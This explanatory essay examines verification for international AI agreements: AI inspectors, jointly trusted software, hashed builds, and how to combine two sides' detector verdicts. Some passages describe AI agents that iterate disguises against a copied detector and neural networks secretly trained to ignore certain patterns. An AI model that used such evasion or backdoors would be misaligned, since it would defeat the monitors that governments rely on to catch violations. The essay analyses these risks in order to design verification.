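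If AI improves, governments might let an AI inspector examine material they would never show to a foreign official. A human inspector who has read a company's code will remember it, but an AI inspector could work on a sealed computer, report a single verdict and then be erased. Nuclear safeguards offer no precedent for this, and the two sides would first have to agree on which AI system to use.

Cheaters would have the same AI agents, and an agent with a copy of the detector could try thousands of disguises until one worked. Kimpson's experiment did not test this, because its disguises did not adapt to the detector. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements, which would matter if AI did much of a developer's work. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that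 it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Verification software that rivals can both trust

After American politicians called for location checks on chips, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its products contained backdoors, The Standard reports. Nvidia denied that they did. Each government would be similarly suspicious of verification software made by the other, fearing that it might miss the other side's violations, expose secrets or produce false reports of cheating. The IAEA can reduce such fears by testing and approving equipment itself, but an agreement between the United States and China might have no neutral body to do so.

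The two sides could develop the software together. The IAEA has built programs jointly with the European Commission, and both Russian and American experts helped it define its model of a secret plant, so such technical cooperation is possible. But Euratom's inspectors have the same interests as the IAEA's, while rivals would be sharing a detector with the people it is meant to catch.

One side could also write the software and let the other inspect it. Each government would read the code, build the program on its own computers and compare hashes to confirm that the two copies match. This should work for a list of rules or a program that repeats calculations. It works badly for a large neural network, because reading billions of weights does not reveal whether someone trained it to ignore a certain pattern. The IAEA's 2025 workshop advised the agency to consider smaller and more transparent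 models for some tasks, and the experiments with chip power used fairly simple classifiers. The most capable AI systems are the hardest to inspect, so distrust could keep a verifier from using them even if they performed best.

Inspection also lets an operator practice evading the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest score, 43 percent, came from a disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier. Both sides would also need to know that the hardware runs the program they approved. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design, but the tools for this comparison still need development.

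The third option is for each side to run its own software on the same signed measurements, so that neither has to trust the other's program. The data would stay in a guarded building, and each program could send out only a short verdict, since a longer report might carry stolen secrets. The parties would have to agree on what happens when the verdicts differ. Suppose each program misses 10 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of honest cases, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either program counts, the combined check would miss 1 percent of violations and raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of honest cases. If both programs must raise an alarm, it would miss 19 percent of violations and raise a false alarm in 0.01 percent of honest cases.

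| Investigation starts if | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either program raises an alarm | 1% | 2% |
| Both programs raise an alarm | 19% | 0.01% |

Requiring both sides' programs to raise an alarm before an investigation would nearly eliminate false accusations, but it would also let either side block every investigation by writing a program that never raises one. Rivals would therefore need to let either program start an investigation, perhaps with a yearly limit to discourage harassment. People from both sides would then examine the evidence.

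Separate programs seem easiest for governments that distrust each other, because the two sides would need to agree only on the measurements. They would still have to share the sensors or install two sets. One side could deliver ten identical sensors, for example, and the other could pick five at random to take apart before allowing the rest into its data centers. Engineers from both countries would have to repeat this whenever the sensors needed replacing.
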